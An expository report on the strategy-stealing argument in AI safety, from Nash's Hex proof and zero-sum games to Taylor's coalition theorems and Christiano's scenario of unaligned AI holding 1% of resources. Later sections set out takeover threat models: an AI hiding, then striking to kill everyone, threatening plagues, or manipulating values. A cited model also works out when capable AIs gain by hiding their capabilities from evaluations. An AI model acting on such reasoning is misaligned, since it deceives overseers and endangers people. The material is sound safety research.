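# The strategy-stealing argument in AI safety, and whether it treats competition as zero-sum

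## What strategy stealing means, and what makes a contest zero-sum

In AI safety, the strategy-stealing argument concerns who will shape the long-run future when parties with different aims compete for it. According to the argument, a group with good aims can copy whatever a rival with bad aims and equal resources does to gain influence, so it should end up with about as much influence. People apply the argument to worlds where some AI systems pursue what humans want and others do not, and to races between companies or countries to build powerful AI first. Critics reply that it assumes competition is zero-sum, with one side's gain always equal to the other's loss, when a war or an AI that nobody controls could ruin everyone.

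The terms "strategy stealing" and "zero-sum" both come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. "Strategy stealing" goes back to a proof about a board game.

### Nash's proof about Hex

Hex is a two-player game played on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually eleven to a side. Each player owns a different pair of opposite edges. They take turns placing a stone of their own color on any empty cell, and the stones never move. The first player to join their two edges with an unbroken chain of their stones wins. The Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash reinvented it a few years later as a graduate student at Princeton.

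Hex cannot end in a draw. Hamkins and Leonessi (2022) sketch the reason in *Infinite Hex is a draw*. A chain that joins the red edges separates the blue edges, so the players cannot both win. On a full board, a walk that starts at one corner and keeps red stones on its left and blue stones on its right always traces a winning chain for one player, so someone must win. A theorem that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 then implies that one player has a winning strategy, meaning a plan that has a reply for every position and wins whatever the opponent does.

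The remaining question is which player has the winning strategy. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, credit the answer to a 1952 paper by Nash.

1. Suppose that the second player has a winning strategy. Call it S.
2. The first player puts a stone anywhere and then pretends that it isn't there. From now on she behaves as if she were the second player and answers each of her opponent's stones as S would, with the colors swapped and the board reflected so that the edges S tries to join become her own.
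3. If S ever calls for the cell where her spare stone already lies, she has what she needs there. She puts a new stone anywhere else, and that one becomes the spare.
4. The spare stone cannot hurt her, since an extra stone of her own color never breaks her chain and never completes her opponent's. So she wins.
5. Now both players have a strategy that always wins, which is impossible. S therefore does not exist, and the winning strategy must belong to the first player.

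The first player "steals" the complete winning strategy that the second player is assumed to have. She doesn't need to see anyone use it, and the proof concludes that no such strategy exists, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction.

Nash's argument requires a symmetric board, so that reflecting one player's plan gives a plan for the other, and it requires that an extra move never hurt the player who has it. Many games lack one of these properties. In some chess positions, every available move worsens the position of the player who must move, so an extra move can hurt. In Go, an extra move can't hurt because a player may pass, but modern rules give the second player compensation points, and a plan that wins only because of those points doesn't work for the first player.

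The proof also needs every game to have exactly one winner. Tic-tac-toe is symmetric and an extra mark does no harm, but it allows draws, so the same reasoning shows only that the second player cannot force a win. Hamkins and Leonessi proved that both players can force a draw on an infinite Hex board. They also point out that having exactly one winner in ordinary Hex depends on neighboring edges sharing exactly one corner cell. If they shared none, a full board could have no winner, and if they shared two, both players could win the same game. With two shared cells, the first player could still take over the second player's plan, but both players could have winning plans without contradiction. Nash's proof would then fail at its final step, which relies on one player's win being the other's loss.

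Strategy stealing also works without a spare stone. In Chomp, another game that Bodwin and Grossman discuss, two players eat a rectangular chocolate bar with poison in its top right square. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it along with everything that remains below it and to its left. Whoever eats the poison loses. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left square. If the second player has no winning reply, this opening wins. If the second player does have a winning reply, that bite would have included the bottom left square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it, left the same bar, and won.

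Neither proof shows a player how to win. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, write that the theorem about Hex offers "not the slightest hint" of how to play, and mathematicians know explicit winning strategies only for fairly small boards. Even for the five-by-five board, a conjecture from 2004 went unproved until Casco and colleagues showed that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee is seven stones long.

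Bodwin and Grossman asked whether the gap between knowing that the first player can win and knowing how reflects a lack of ingenuity or something deeper. They showed that finding a good first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning that there is almost certainly no fast general method for it, in a broad class of games like Hex and in another like Chomp. Their simplest example is an artificial game in which the first player chooses which side to play in some other two-player game that cannot end in a draw. One side must have a winning strategy, so the first player can certainly win by choosing it, but working out which side that is is exactly as hard as solving the original game.

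### When a contest is zero-sum

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, by that player's own standards. A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, as when the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. It is *constant-sum* if they add up to the same total in every outcome. The zero point for payoffs is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so the difference between the two doesn't matter and people use the terms interchangeably.

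In a *unit-sum* game, the payoffs are shares that are never negative and always add up to 1. Such a game can describe a contest among any number of players for fractions of something, such as influence over the future. In a *symmetric* game, swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else. Symmetry doesn't determine whether a game is zero-sum. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric and zero-sum. Two neighbors who each choose between burning their garbage and carting it away are also in a symmetric game, but it need not be zero-sum, because both may be worse off if both burn it than if neither does.

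Competition is *negative-sum* when it leaves every party worse off than some available alternative would. The term cannot literally mean that payoffs add up to less than zero, because the zero point is arbitrary. For example, if two heirs each spend a third of the estate on lawyers and then split what remains evenly, each gets a sixth, when an even split at the start would have given each a half.

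Units of payoff are arbitrary too, so simply adding the two players' payoffs, U₁ and U₂, can mislead. The proper test allows for rescaling. A two-player game is constant-sum if there are positive weights a and b that make aU₁ + bU₂ the same in every outcome.

In a small example game, Ann and Bob each put down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 1; if they differ, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 3. With a = 1 and b = 2, the weighted total is 6 both times, so the game passes, although the plain sums of 5 and 3 make it look as if the players could gain jointly. Dividing the weighted payoffs by 6 makes the game unit-sum, with Ann getting two thirds or nothing and Bob getting the rest. Now suppose either player can also knock over the table, which ends the game with 0 for both.

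| Outcome | Ann's payoff, U₁ | Bob's payoff, U₂ | U₁ + 2U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins match | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Coins differ | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Table goes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other weights make this version zero-sum. For matching and differing coins to give the same total, b must be twice a, but then those outcomes total 6a and the overturned table totals 0. A quicker test is to look for an outcome that is worse for both players than another. Any positive weights give it a lower total, so the game can't be zero-sum. The overturned table is such an outcome, since Ann and Bob both prefer matching coins. Extinction would be another in a contest between two developers who both want to survive.

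A contest over a scarce resource is not necessarily zero-sum, because payoffs measure what the players want. Dividing a fixed plot of land is a constant-sum game for two misers who value every acre equally, but it may not be for two siblings who care about each other, because each also values what the other receives.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove that the rescaling test identifies exactly the games between complete opponents. A game is strictly competitive if, for any outcomes x and y, one player likes x at least as much as y exactly when the other likes y at least as much as x. They show that this condition holds for gambles over outcomes, as well as for the outcomes themselves, if and only if U₂ = −αU₁ + β for some number β and some positive number α. This means that αU₁ + U₂ always equals β, which is the rescaling test with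 a = α and b = 1.

The condition about gambles matters a good deal for races. Suppose that Ann can win everything (10 for her, 0 for Bob), Bob can win everything (0 for her, 10 for Bob), or they can compromise (8 each). Ann and Bob rank these three outcomes in opposite orders, but both prefer the compromise to a coin toss for everything, which is worth only 5 to each of them on average. The contest therefore isn't zero-sum, and it fails the test because no positive weights a and b make 10a, 10b and 8a + 8b all equal.

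Failing the test does not always change how people play, however. Suppose that in the coin game without the overturned table, smoke from Bob's side takes 2 points from Ann whenever he plays heads, whatever she does. The game is no longer constant-sum, but Ann cannot affect the smoke and Bob does not suffer from it, so each has the same best replies as before. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) gives the general rule that adding to a player's payoffs an amount that depends only on what the others do leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Players can therefore harm one another while behaving exactly as they would in a zero-sum game, and although they have something to bargain about, they have no reason to change course on their own.

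*Zero-sum thinking* is the habit of treating another's gain as one's own loss when it need not be. A Hex player who treats the opponent's gain as a loss isn't making this mistake, because in Hex it is one. Anyone who accuses a view about AI of zero-sum thinking therefore has to show that the contest in question is neither constant-sum nor close to it.

### From the board to AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named the AI version in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one that does not pursue what the people it works for want. Flexible influence means resources or power, such as money, that the holder can decide how to use later.

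The AI safety argument takes its name from game theory, but the game-theory proof doesn't carry over. Hex has two players who take turns, a symmetric board and a single winner, whereas many parties act on the future at once, influence over it comes in degrees, and humans and AIs are not in symmetric positions. Nash imagined a strategy in order to show that it could not exist. Christiano's unaligned AI may have a real strategy, and humans, helped by aligned AIs that pursue what their users want, would have to find their own version and carry it out. A proof that a matching strategy exists would be little help to them, as it is to a Hex player, unless it also showed what the strategy was. The closest thing to a proof in the AI case is a theorem about majority coalitions in Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which introduces the unit-sum condition.

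In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, said that the "assumption" seemed to be really a goal, which was to work on whatever would make the statement true. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, of the form "if strategy stealing holds, this AI design leads to an acceptable outcome", and that he would welcome a better name for the goal. Dai also noticed that people, himself included, conflated the narrow claim about influence with a stronger claim that equal influence would lead to a good future. This report is about the narrow claim. It could fail in a constant-sum contest if humans were unable to copy what the AI does, and most of the possible failures Christiano lists are of that kind.

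Whether a contest is constant-sum matters most directly in a race to build powerful AI. In a constant-sum race between two developers, whatever one gives up by slowing down goes to the other, so no agreement can make both better off, and each has reason to push as hard as it can. But if a rushed system might escape everyone's control, both developers may prefer a careful rival's victory to that outcome. An agreement to slow down could then help both, and a developer who cares little about the danger may gain from threats and gambles that a careful one would not want to copy.

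## The theorem about majority coalitions

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, asked how much of a fixed total a large group can secure when everyone acts at once and nobody knows all the relevant facts. She proved that a large enough group can often copy its opponents to secure a share of the total equal to its share of the players.

### Players, shares and coalitions

In Taylor's model, n players each choose an action from the same list. Their actions, together with a fact X that none of them knows, determine each player's share. The game is symmetric and unit-sum, with shares that are never negative and add up to 1.

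Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, has an example of such an X. The sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, people disagree about which, and they buy solar panels that absorb one color or the other. Suppose 60 of every 100 panels sold absorb green. Someone who buys ten of those 100 can choose six green and four blue and collect a tenth of the energy whichever color the sun turns. If she instead buys ten green panels while the others keep to 54 green and 36 blue, she gets about 16% of the energy under a green sun and none under a blue one. Copying the overall split protects her share without her having to predict the sun's color, although she gives up the chance to profit from a good guess.

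A coalition is a set of players who choose together. Its policy π gives a probability to each combination of actions its members might take, so the members can coordinate, for example by flipping one coin and all following it. If a coalition C faces a single rival R, its expected total for a given value x of the unknown fact is

r(x) = Σ π_C(a_C) · π_R(a_R) · (the shares that C's members get from x, a_C and a_R),

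where the sum runs over all combinations of actions a_C and a_R. Taylor looked for policies that make r(x) large for every x.

Taylor's post misstates the symmetry condition. It defines symmetry by the formula s_i(x, a₁, …, aₙ) = s_p(i)(x, a_p(1), …, a_p(n)), where s_i is player i's share and p is any rearrangement of the players. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-player game, Odd One Out, that is symmetric but violates this formula. Each player picks A or B. A player who differs from both of the others gets everything, and if all three agree, each gets a third. If p sends player 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the formula requires player 1's share when the choices are A, B, B to equal player 2's share when they are B, B, A. But player 1 gets everything in the first case, and player 2 gets nothing in the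 second. *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (Ham, 2013) traces the same error to a 1986 economics paper and proves that with three or more players, the formula forces everyone's payoffs to be identical. In a unit-sum game, each player would then get 1/n whatever anyone did. The correct condition is that if player p(i) does what player i did before, for every i, then player p(i) gets what player i got. Taylor's proofs work with that condition.

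Theorem 1 states that for any number of players and any ε above zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any coalition with more than half the players can expect at least 1 − ε of the shares. In the game Taylor constructs, everyone picks a number from 1 to k, where k is at least 1/ε, and the players who picked the most popular number split all the shares evenly. The coalition draws a number at random and all its members pick it. That number is always the most popular, and each outsider has a one in k chance of picking it. With 60 players against 40 and k = 1,000, the coalition expects at least 99.9% of the shares. So no policy can guarantee a minority much in every game.

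However, the 60 players' advantage depends on keeping their number secret. If the 40 outsiders learn it, they pick it too, everyone gets 1%, and the coalition is back to 60%.

A smaller game shows how much two allies can gain from sharing a secret. In the game Hughes and colleagues call Matching, a player who differs from both others gets nothing and the other two get half each; if all three agree, each gets a third. Two allies can flip one coin in private and both follow it. The third player then gets nothing half the time and a third the other half, which averages to one sixth. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the same game in different units. It shows that the allies gain nothing if they have to randomize separately, because whatever probabilities they choose, the third player has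 a reply that earns her at least a third on average. In Odd One Out, the allies don't need a coin, because one can pick A and the other B, so that the third player matches one of them and gets nothing.

### Copying the opponent

Theorem 2 covers every symmetric unit-sum game. Let k be a whole number greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, then for any policy the other players use, the coalition has a reply that earns at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X turns out to be.

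1. Treat all the outsiders as one rival with m players and policy π. The rival has at most n/k players, so the coalition is large enough to form k − 1 groups of m players each, perhaps with some players left over.
2. Each group draws its own combination of actions from π, independently of the rival and of the other groups. The leftover players do anything they like.
3. Imagine that the rival and one of the groups trade places. Both draw from the same policy, and independently, so every combination of actions is exactly as likely as before. By symmetry, the group and the rival have the same expected share. Call it v.
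4. The rival and the k − 1 groups get v each. If the leftover players get L, then kv + L = 1. Since L cannot be negative, v is at most 1/k, and the coalition gets 1 − v, which is at least (k − 1)/k.

The value of v may depend on X, but the four steps work for each possible X, so the coalition doesn't need to know which one is true.

With 99 players against 1, the coalition forms 99 groups of one, and all 100 players expect an equal share. With 75 against 25, it forms three groups of 25 and gets 75%. With 60 against 40, it can form only one group of 40, and the other 20 players might get nothing, so the theorem guarantees only 50%. In general, a coalition of n players against m others can form at most k groups of size m, where k is n/m rounded down.

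| Coalition and rival | Groups that copy the rival | Players left over | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 1 | 99 groups of 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 97 and 3 | 32 groups of 3 | 1 | 97.0% |
| 75 and 25 | 3 groups of 25 | 0 | 75% |
| 70 and 30 | 2 groups of 30 | 10 | 66.7% |
| 60 and 40 | 1 group of 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 51 and 49 | 1 group of 49 | 2 | 50% |

The guarantee rises in steps. Any coalition of 50 to 66 players out of 100 is guaranteed half, and adding a 67th player raises the guarantee to two thirds. Against a small rival the steps are tiny, and the coalition is guaranteed a final share close to its starting share.

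The groups have to draw separately. Suppose that in Odd One Out a lone rival faces two allies and flips a fair coin to choose between A and B. If each ally flips her own coin, all three players are in the same position, so the allies get two thirds between them on average. If the allies instead flip one coin and both follow it, the rival differs from them half the time and takes everything, and she gets a third the other half of the time. Her average rises to two thirds and the allies are left with one third, even though each ally still chooses A or B with equal probability, just as the rival does.

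### Armstrong's color game

A majority coalition can't always guarantee itself a proportional share, even though it seems wasteful for a coalition with 60% of the players to settle for half. Subtracting 1/n from everyone's share turns the game into a zero-sum one, and Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed that a majority sometimes can't avoid a loss in a symmetric zero-sum game. In a commenter's simplified version of his example, five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common color pay 1 each, and those who chose the less common color split the money. If all five choose the same color, nobody pays.

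Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 5 makes the game unit-sum. The players with the rarer color then split the entire payoff.

| How the five divide | Payoff to each with the common color | Payoff to each with the rare color | The same, as shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0 | – | 1/5 each |
| 4 and 1 | −1 | +4 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 and 2 | −1 | +1.5 | 0 and 1/2 |

Two of the players form a pair, and one takes red and the other blue. The remaining three have only two options. If they all choose the same color, they lose 3 between them and the pair gains 3. If they split two and one, two of them lose 1 each and the third gains 1.5, for a joint loss of 0.5. Watching the pair choose first wouldn't help them. The three make up 60% of the players but can get at most (3 − 0.5)/5, or 50%, of the shares.

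Theorem 2 guarantees a 60% coalition exactly that. The bound is tight because this game is a counterexample to any stronger guarantee for such a coalition across all symmetric unit-sum games.

Armstrong's game also extends to other sizes. Suppose the rival has m players, everyone chooses among m colors, and the players with the rarest color, or with any color tied for rarest, split everything evenly. The rival's members each take a different color. If each of the rarest colors has c players, one of those c belongs to the rival, so the rival gets exactly 1/c of the total. The coalition wants c to be as large as possible, but with n players spread over m colors, c cannot exceed n/m rounded down, which is the k in the theorem. With 34 colors, for instance, 34 players can limit the other 66 to half of the shares.

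The coalition of three in the five-player game does badly because one of its members has no partner, not because of its size. With seven players and two colors, a coalition of four can put two members on each color and take at least two thirds of the shares from a coalition of three.

### What symmetry and the fixed total each contribute

Step 3 relies on symmetry, which makes a copied policy worth as much to the copier as to the original owner. If the rules awarded half of everything to player 1 before anyone moved, the shares would still add up to 1, but the other 99 players together could never get more than half, however faithfully they copied.

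There are also milder failures. Ham describes games whose players sit in a circle, where it makes no difference to them if everyone moves one seat along, but it does if two of their opponents swap seats. Every seat is equally good, yet in a larger circle of this kind, two players who sit side by side may have a joint plan that is useless to two who sit apart. Ham also uses Matching Pennies as an example of a fair game that fails the ordinary definition of symmetry. One player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants a match always plays heads, an opponent who also plays heads loses every time, so the right way to copy her is to play tails.

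The argument uses the fixed total only at step 4. Without it, equal groups still expect equal amounts, but the argument no longer determines what those amounts are. Suppose four boats share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and each uses either lines or dynamite. Each boat that uses dynamite destroys 20 tonnes but gets a double share of what remains. If one rival uses dynamite and the other three boats use lines, 80 tonnes remain. The rival gets 32 and the others get 16 each, or 48 together. If the three copy the rival, only 20 tonnes remain, and they get 15 together. Copying raises their fraction of the catch from 60% to 75%, as symmetry requires, but reduces the amount they catch by more than two thirds.

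Whether the three boats should copy the fourth depends on what they want. If they cared only about their share of the catch, the payoffs would be those shares, the game would be unit-sum again, and they should use dynamite. If they want fish, the theorem gives them no reason to use dynamite. Four boats with lines get 25 tonnes each, while four boats with dynamite get 5 each. They could not all lose like this if the total catch were fixed.

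Step 4 also needs the rule that shares are never negative, which limits how much a rival can take from a player without a partner. In the money version of the color game, the best play for the coalition of three amounts to forming a second pair, one red and one blue, with the leftover player losing 1. Each pair gains 0.5. If the rules allowed the leftover player to lose 1,000, each pair would gain 500, and the coalition of three would lose 500 overall.

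### What the coalition has to know and do

Theorem 2 gives the coalition a good reply to a policy it already knows. Taylor acknowledged that the coalition must know something about what its rivals are doing to copy them. How restrictive this is depends on X.

If X is known and the list of actions is finite, the coalition doesn't need to know its rival's policy. The coalition and its rival are then in effect the two players of a constant-sum game. By the minimax theorem, which Hughes and colleagues recount, each side of such a game has a randomized strategy that guarantees it as much as it could guarantee by seeing its opponent's policy before choosing its own. Theorem 2 shows that the coalition can earn at least (k − 1)/k if it sees the rival's policy, so some single policy earns at least that much against every rival policy. Such a policy is easy to describe when the rival is a lone player.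 Every symmetric game of this kind has an equilibrium in which all players randomize in the same way, and as Buck and colleagues note, the other n − 1 players can play it without coordinating. The lone player then cannot expect more than 1/n.

This fails when X is unknown. In the colored sun example with two buyers who can afford one panel each, a buyer takes all the energy if only she has the right color, and the two split it if both or neither are right. If the rival buys green with probability q, a buyer who does the same expects half of the energy whichever color the sun turns. If she doesn't know q, she has to choose her own probability g of buying green. She then expects g/2 if the sun turns green and the rival bought green, and (1 − g)/2 if the sun turns blue and the rival bought blue. The most she can guarantee is a quarter, at g = 1/2. She could guarantee half if she knew either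 the rival's policy or the color the sun would turn.

Taylor also considered spying. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a huge coalition would be unwise to rely on sharing a random draw that its rival cannot see. The policy in Theorem 2 requires less coordination, because players share draws only within groups the size of the rival, and the rival needs that much coordination for its own policy. The draws must still stay hidden until the rival has acted. In Matching, two allies who copy a coin-flipping rival limit her to a third on average, but she gets 5/12 if she can see both of their choices before making hers.

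Another assumption of the model is that a coalition acts as one. In the color game, the three allies secure half of the shares, or a sixth each if they divide it evenly. Two of them could drop the third, take red and blue between them, and have a quarter each. Hughes and colleagues found that such temptations are common. In 54% of the 1,000 symmetric three-player, two-action games they sampled, one player could, by following a fixed policy, put the other two in a social dilemma, where both would gain by cooperating but greed or fear gives them a reason not to.

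They also set two AI agents that learn by trial and error, each from its own rewards, against a third that never changed its action. In Odd One Out, the learners drifted toward always avoiding the third agent's action, which made that agent the odd one out every time and left them with nothing. If both had copied it, they would have won two thirds of the reward between them, as Theorem 2 guarantees, and if only one had, they would have won all of it. Agents that could sign contracts with one another did better in a toy model of economic competition, so it may be possible to fix this failure to coordinate, but the theorem assumes that coalition members can already coordinate.

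Taylor thought the larger problem was that real actions depend on context. Her players all choose from the same list of actions, but in the world the best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one already has. If a landowner gets rich by drilling for oil, a neighbor with no oil can't do the same, but could copy something more general, such as finding out what the land is good for and selling that. Taylor suggested treating each "action" as a recipe of this kind, which turns a player's circumstances into a plan. She did not see how to work out the recipe from another agent's behavior, and left that for further work.

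## A world where unaligned AI holds 1% of resources

Christiano's 2019 post begins with a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He hoped that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human ends. By Taylor's theorem about coalitions, humans get that share on average if they can form 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI does, and the strategy-stealing assumption is that they can. The influence also has to be flexible, because humans still have to work out what they want to use it for, unlike an AI with a fixed goal such as making paperclips.

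The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses two investment firms to show why copying a competitor's strategy matters. Each starts with $50, but one triples its money every year while the other doubles it. After ten years, the slower firm has less than 2% of the total. A big head start only delays this. If humans began with 99% of resources and doubled them every year while the AI tripled its own, the AI would overtake them in the twelfth year, and after twenty years humans would hold about 3%. If humans could copy whatever made the AI grow faster, the split would stay at 99 to 1. People who had mistakenly given 1% of their power to an unaligned AI would then lose only that 1%.

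### Why the shares might stay the same

Most ways to gain influence involve gathering resources that serve any goal. If an unaligned AI makes money, Christiano argued, an aligned AI can do the same and put the money in a different bank account. Strategies that rely on allies are harder to copy. If someone gains influence by working mainly with people who share her values, others can copy her only if their values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Christiano also imagined a parliament with obscure procedures that help only one set of values. For copying to work there, the losers would need the option of setting up a fairer parliament, and he wasn't sure that would be enough.

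His other reason is that the resources anyone can eventually reach depend mostly on distant stars, which nobody can affect yet. Settling space sooner would bring slightly more within reach, but only slightly, because our decisions change the starting date by decades and astronomical events take billions of years. He concluded that our actions now affect the long run mainly by changing how much weight different preferences carry, or by causing extinction.

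Apart from the possibility of extinction, this is close to a constant-sum contest, in which the universe is fixed and only its division is in doubt. Christiano expected groups with different aims to eventually settle on efficient outcomes, which nobody could change to everyone's benefit, though he admitted that bargaining might fail. Wei Dai objected that this amounts to saying that coordination is easy in the long run, when it could be hard, especially across cosmic distances. Even efficient outcomes wouldn't make the contest constant-sum. In the example where Ann could win everything, Bob could win everything, or they could compromise, all three outcomes were efficient, but both players preferred the compromise to a coin toss for everything.

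Christiano thought strategy stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided that people then study the risk from each way it might fail. He valued it partly because it lowers the bar for alignment research, since an AI would only have to let people gather influence as well as an unaligned AI could, so that they can decide later what a good future looks like.

Readers were less confident. In a poll attached to Christiano's post, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median answer was 28%, and only four people answered above 50%.

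### Eleven possible failures

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. In a comment under his post, Lukas Finnveden traced nine of them to three causes: some goals make influence easier to gain, the real contest isn't zero-sum, and humans want other things besides influence.

| Possible failure | Finnveden's explanation |
|---|---|
| People can build smart AI but can't align it | Some goals have an advantage |
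| Later generations have different values | – |
| Institutions pursue aims of their own | Some goals have an advantage |
| Human values need living humans | Some goals have an advantage; humans want other things |
| Rivals can manipulate what humans want | Some goals have an advantage; humans want other things |
| Some values are easier to argue for | Some goals have an advantage; humans want other things |
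| A small group can threaten to ruin everything | Not zero-sum |
| Reckless groups take risks that careful ones refuse | Not zero-sum |
| Simple goals make it easier to unite | Some goals have an advantage |
| Some influence may run through simulated worlds | – |
| Humans spend resources on other things | Humans want other things |

Christiano thought the most important failure was that people might learn to build smart AIs without learning to align them. If every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would only help people who want paperclips. Finnveden argues more generally that an AI is easier to build for a goal whose achievement is easy to check. For example, a publisher can count clicks but has no comparable measure of how much wiser its readers have become.

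Institutions may have the same bias. If large groups of people work together much better when they pursue short-term numbers, society could end up pursuing those numbers whether or not anyone values them. Christiano worried less about this because he thought institutions were still weak compared with the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends, which people then spend as they choose.

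Human values are also at a disadvantage because the simplest way to specify them is to point at a human. An AI told to do what Paul wants needs Paul to be alive and in his right mind. A rival AI that wants only paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, or it can try to change what Paul wants. But machines rely on complicated infrastructure, so this asymmetry could also favor humans. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and have their AIs revive them later. Christiano thought that this would work but almost certainly wouldn't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy about it.

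Only two of the eleven failures arise because the contest isn't zero-sum. A small group could demand a larger share by threatening to destroy everything, and a reckless group could take gambles that careful groups would avoid. Finnveden added that some groups want others to have less and may shrink the total to make that happen. Small groups also have little reason to spend resources on things that benefit everybody, such as a lower risk of extinction.

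Suppose that a precaution would raise everyone's chance of survival by one percentage point, but whoever takes it must give up 0.1% of the future's resources. A united humanity that expects 99% of the future would gain almost 1% from the precaution and should take it. The AI would gain only 0.01%, so it leaves the precaution to the humans. If the humans split into 99 groups that each copied the AI, nobody would take the precaution and everyone would run the extra risk. Copying harms these groups for the same reason it harmed the boats that copied a rival's use of dynamite.

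The remaining failures arise because people want things other than influence. Suppose that the AI invests all of its 1% in gaining influence, while humans invest a tenth of their 99% and spend the rest on living well. The AI then invests 1 unit for every 9.9 that humans invest. If influence is proportional to investment, the AI ends up with 1/10.9 of it, or about 9% instead of 1%.

Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. That is correct if humans set aside their 9.9 units and let them grow. If they spend nine tenths of each year's returns, the AI's advantage keeps growing. With returns of 10% a year, the AI's resources would grow by 10% and the humans' by 1%, so an AI that started with 1% of all resources would catch up with the humans after about 54 years. Dai thought that even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential value,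 if people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term. Christiano replied that he also worried about people neglecting the long-term future, and especially that they might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

People also care how they gain resources, and an agent without scruples could pull ahead of them unless the majority agreed to crush it. Dai gave the example of a strategy that requires running large numbers of programs that suffer. An unaligned AI might even choose such a strategy because decent people would refuse to copy it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

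Finnveden's explanations leave out two ways strategy stealing can fail. First, part of our influence may run through simulations of civilizations like ours. Second, values change from one generation to the next, which Christiano called the most obvious and important way that strategy stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them. Christiano wasn't very troubled by this, because he felt that each generation should give way to the next as earlier ones had done. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would let people choose whether to hand over to their successors at all.

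### Secrecy and first strikes

An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources might hide, prepare, and then kill everyone in a single attack that nobody can block, rather than compete for a larger share. Humans could in principle match this strategy by destroying the AI first, but they can't do that if they don't know it exists.

A first strike does not break the parity result if everyone is equally able to carry one out. If 100 groups, one of them the AI, are equally good at hiding and attacking, and whoever strikes first takes everything, then the AI wins 1% of the time and humans still get 99% of resources on average. But people and AIs are not equally vulnerable. Billions of people live in the open at known addresses, while copies of an AI could be running in any data center, and a plague would kill the people and leave the AI unharmed. Most human groups would also refuse to win by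 exterminating the others, whereas the example assumes that every group would try to strike first.

Secrecy about a plan is less of a problem than secrecy about the AI's existence. When Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might follow a strategy that its aligned rival could not observe or understand, Christiano answered that he imagined the aligned AI finding its strategy by the same procedure the unaligned one had used, not by watching and copying it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* similarly proposes copying a way of thinking instead of a sequence of actions. For example, humans could use the kind of reasoning that might discover a way to kill all humans, even though they don't want to do that.

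Knowing a strategy may still not be enough to copy it. The same essay points out that a human Go player may know that the program AlphaGo searches through enormous numbers of possible moves, but she can't do this in her head. Likewise, a hedge fund may know that its competitor trains a model on market data but be unable to do the same without machine learning engineers. If it had the competitor's exact data and code, it might not need them. The essay therefore suggests that research into how AIs work internally could help humans copy them by giving a detailed enough picture of their strategies.

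Christiano also argued that a large coalition need not copy a minority's strategy, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, as a town stops burglars. Humans who worked together to shut down unaligned AIs could end up with more than their original 99% of resources.

That reply depends on humans finding the AI, and their power to stop it gives it a reason to hide. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI whose capability and alignment are independent. In the model, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. If continuing to run is worth V to the AI, and an evaluation exposes its concealment with probability η, then hiding gives it an expected (1 − η)V. Whenever the AI gives up less than this in order to hide, all highly capable AIs hide their capability in every equilibrium in which they don't randomize.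 If evaluations catch 80% of attempts, for example, hiding is worthwhile unless the AI must give up more than a fifth of V to do it.

In this model, aligned AIs also hide, because humans would halt them too. Catching an AI hiding would therefore give no evidence that it was unaligned. A majority that plans to rely on stopping a minority needs evaluations that are very hard to fool, or some way to assure a capable AI that it won't be halted if it is honest.

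### Whether an AI that defers to people can keep up

In the comments under Christiano's post, Dai called the "strategy-stealing assumption" a goal rather than an assumption, and he proposed the name "strategy matching" because "stealing" suggested literal copying. He also noted that the goal makes sense only if equal influence would get people most of what they want and if the goal isn't too hard to achieve. Otherwise, he thought, it would be better to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, either by seeking a large enough lead or by getting the world's governments to coordinate.

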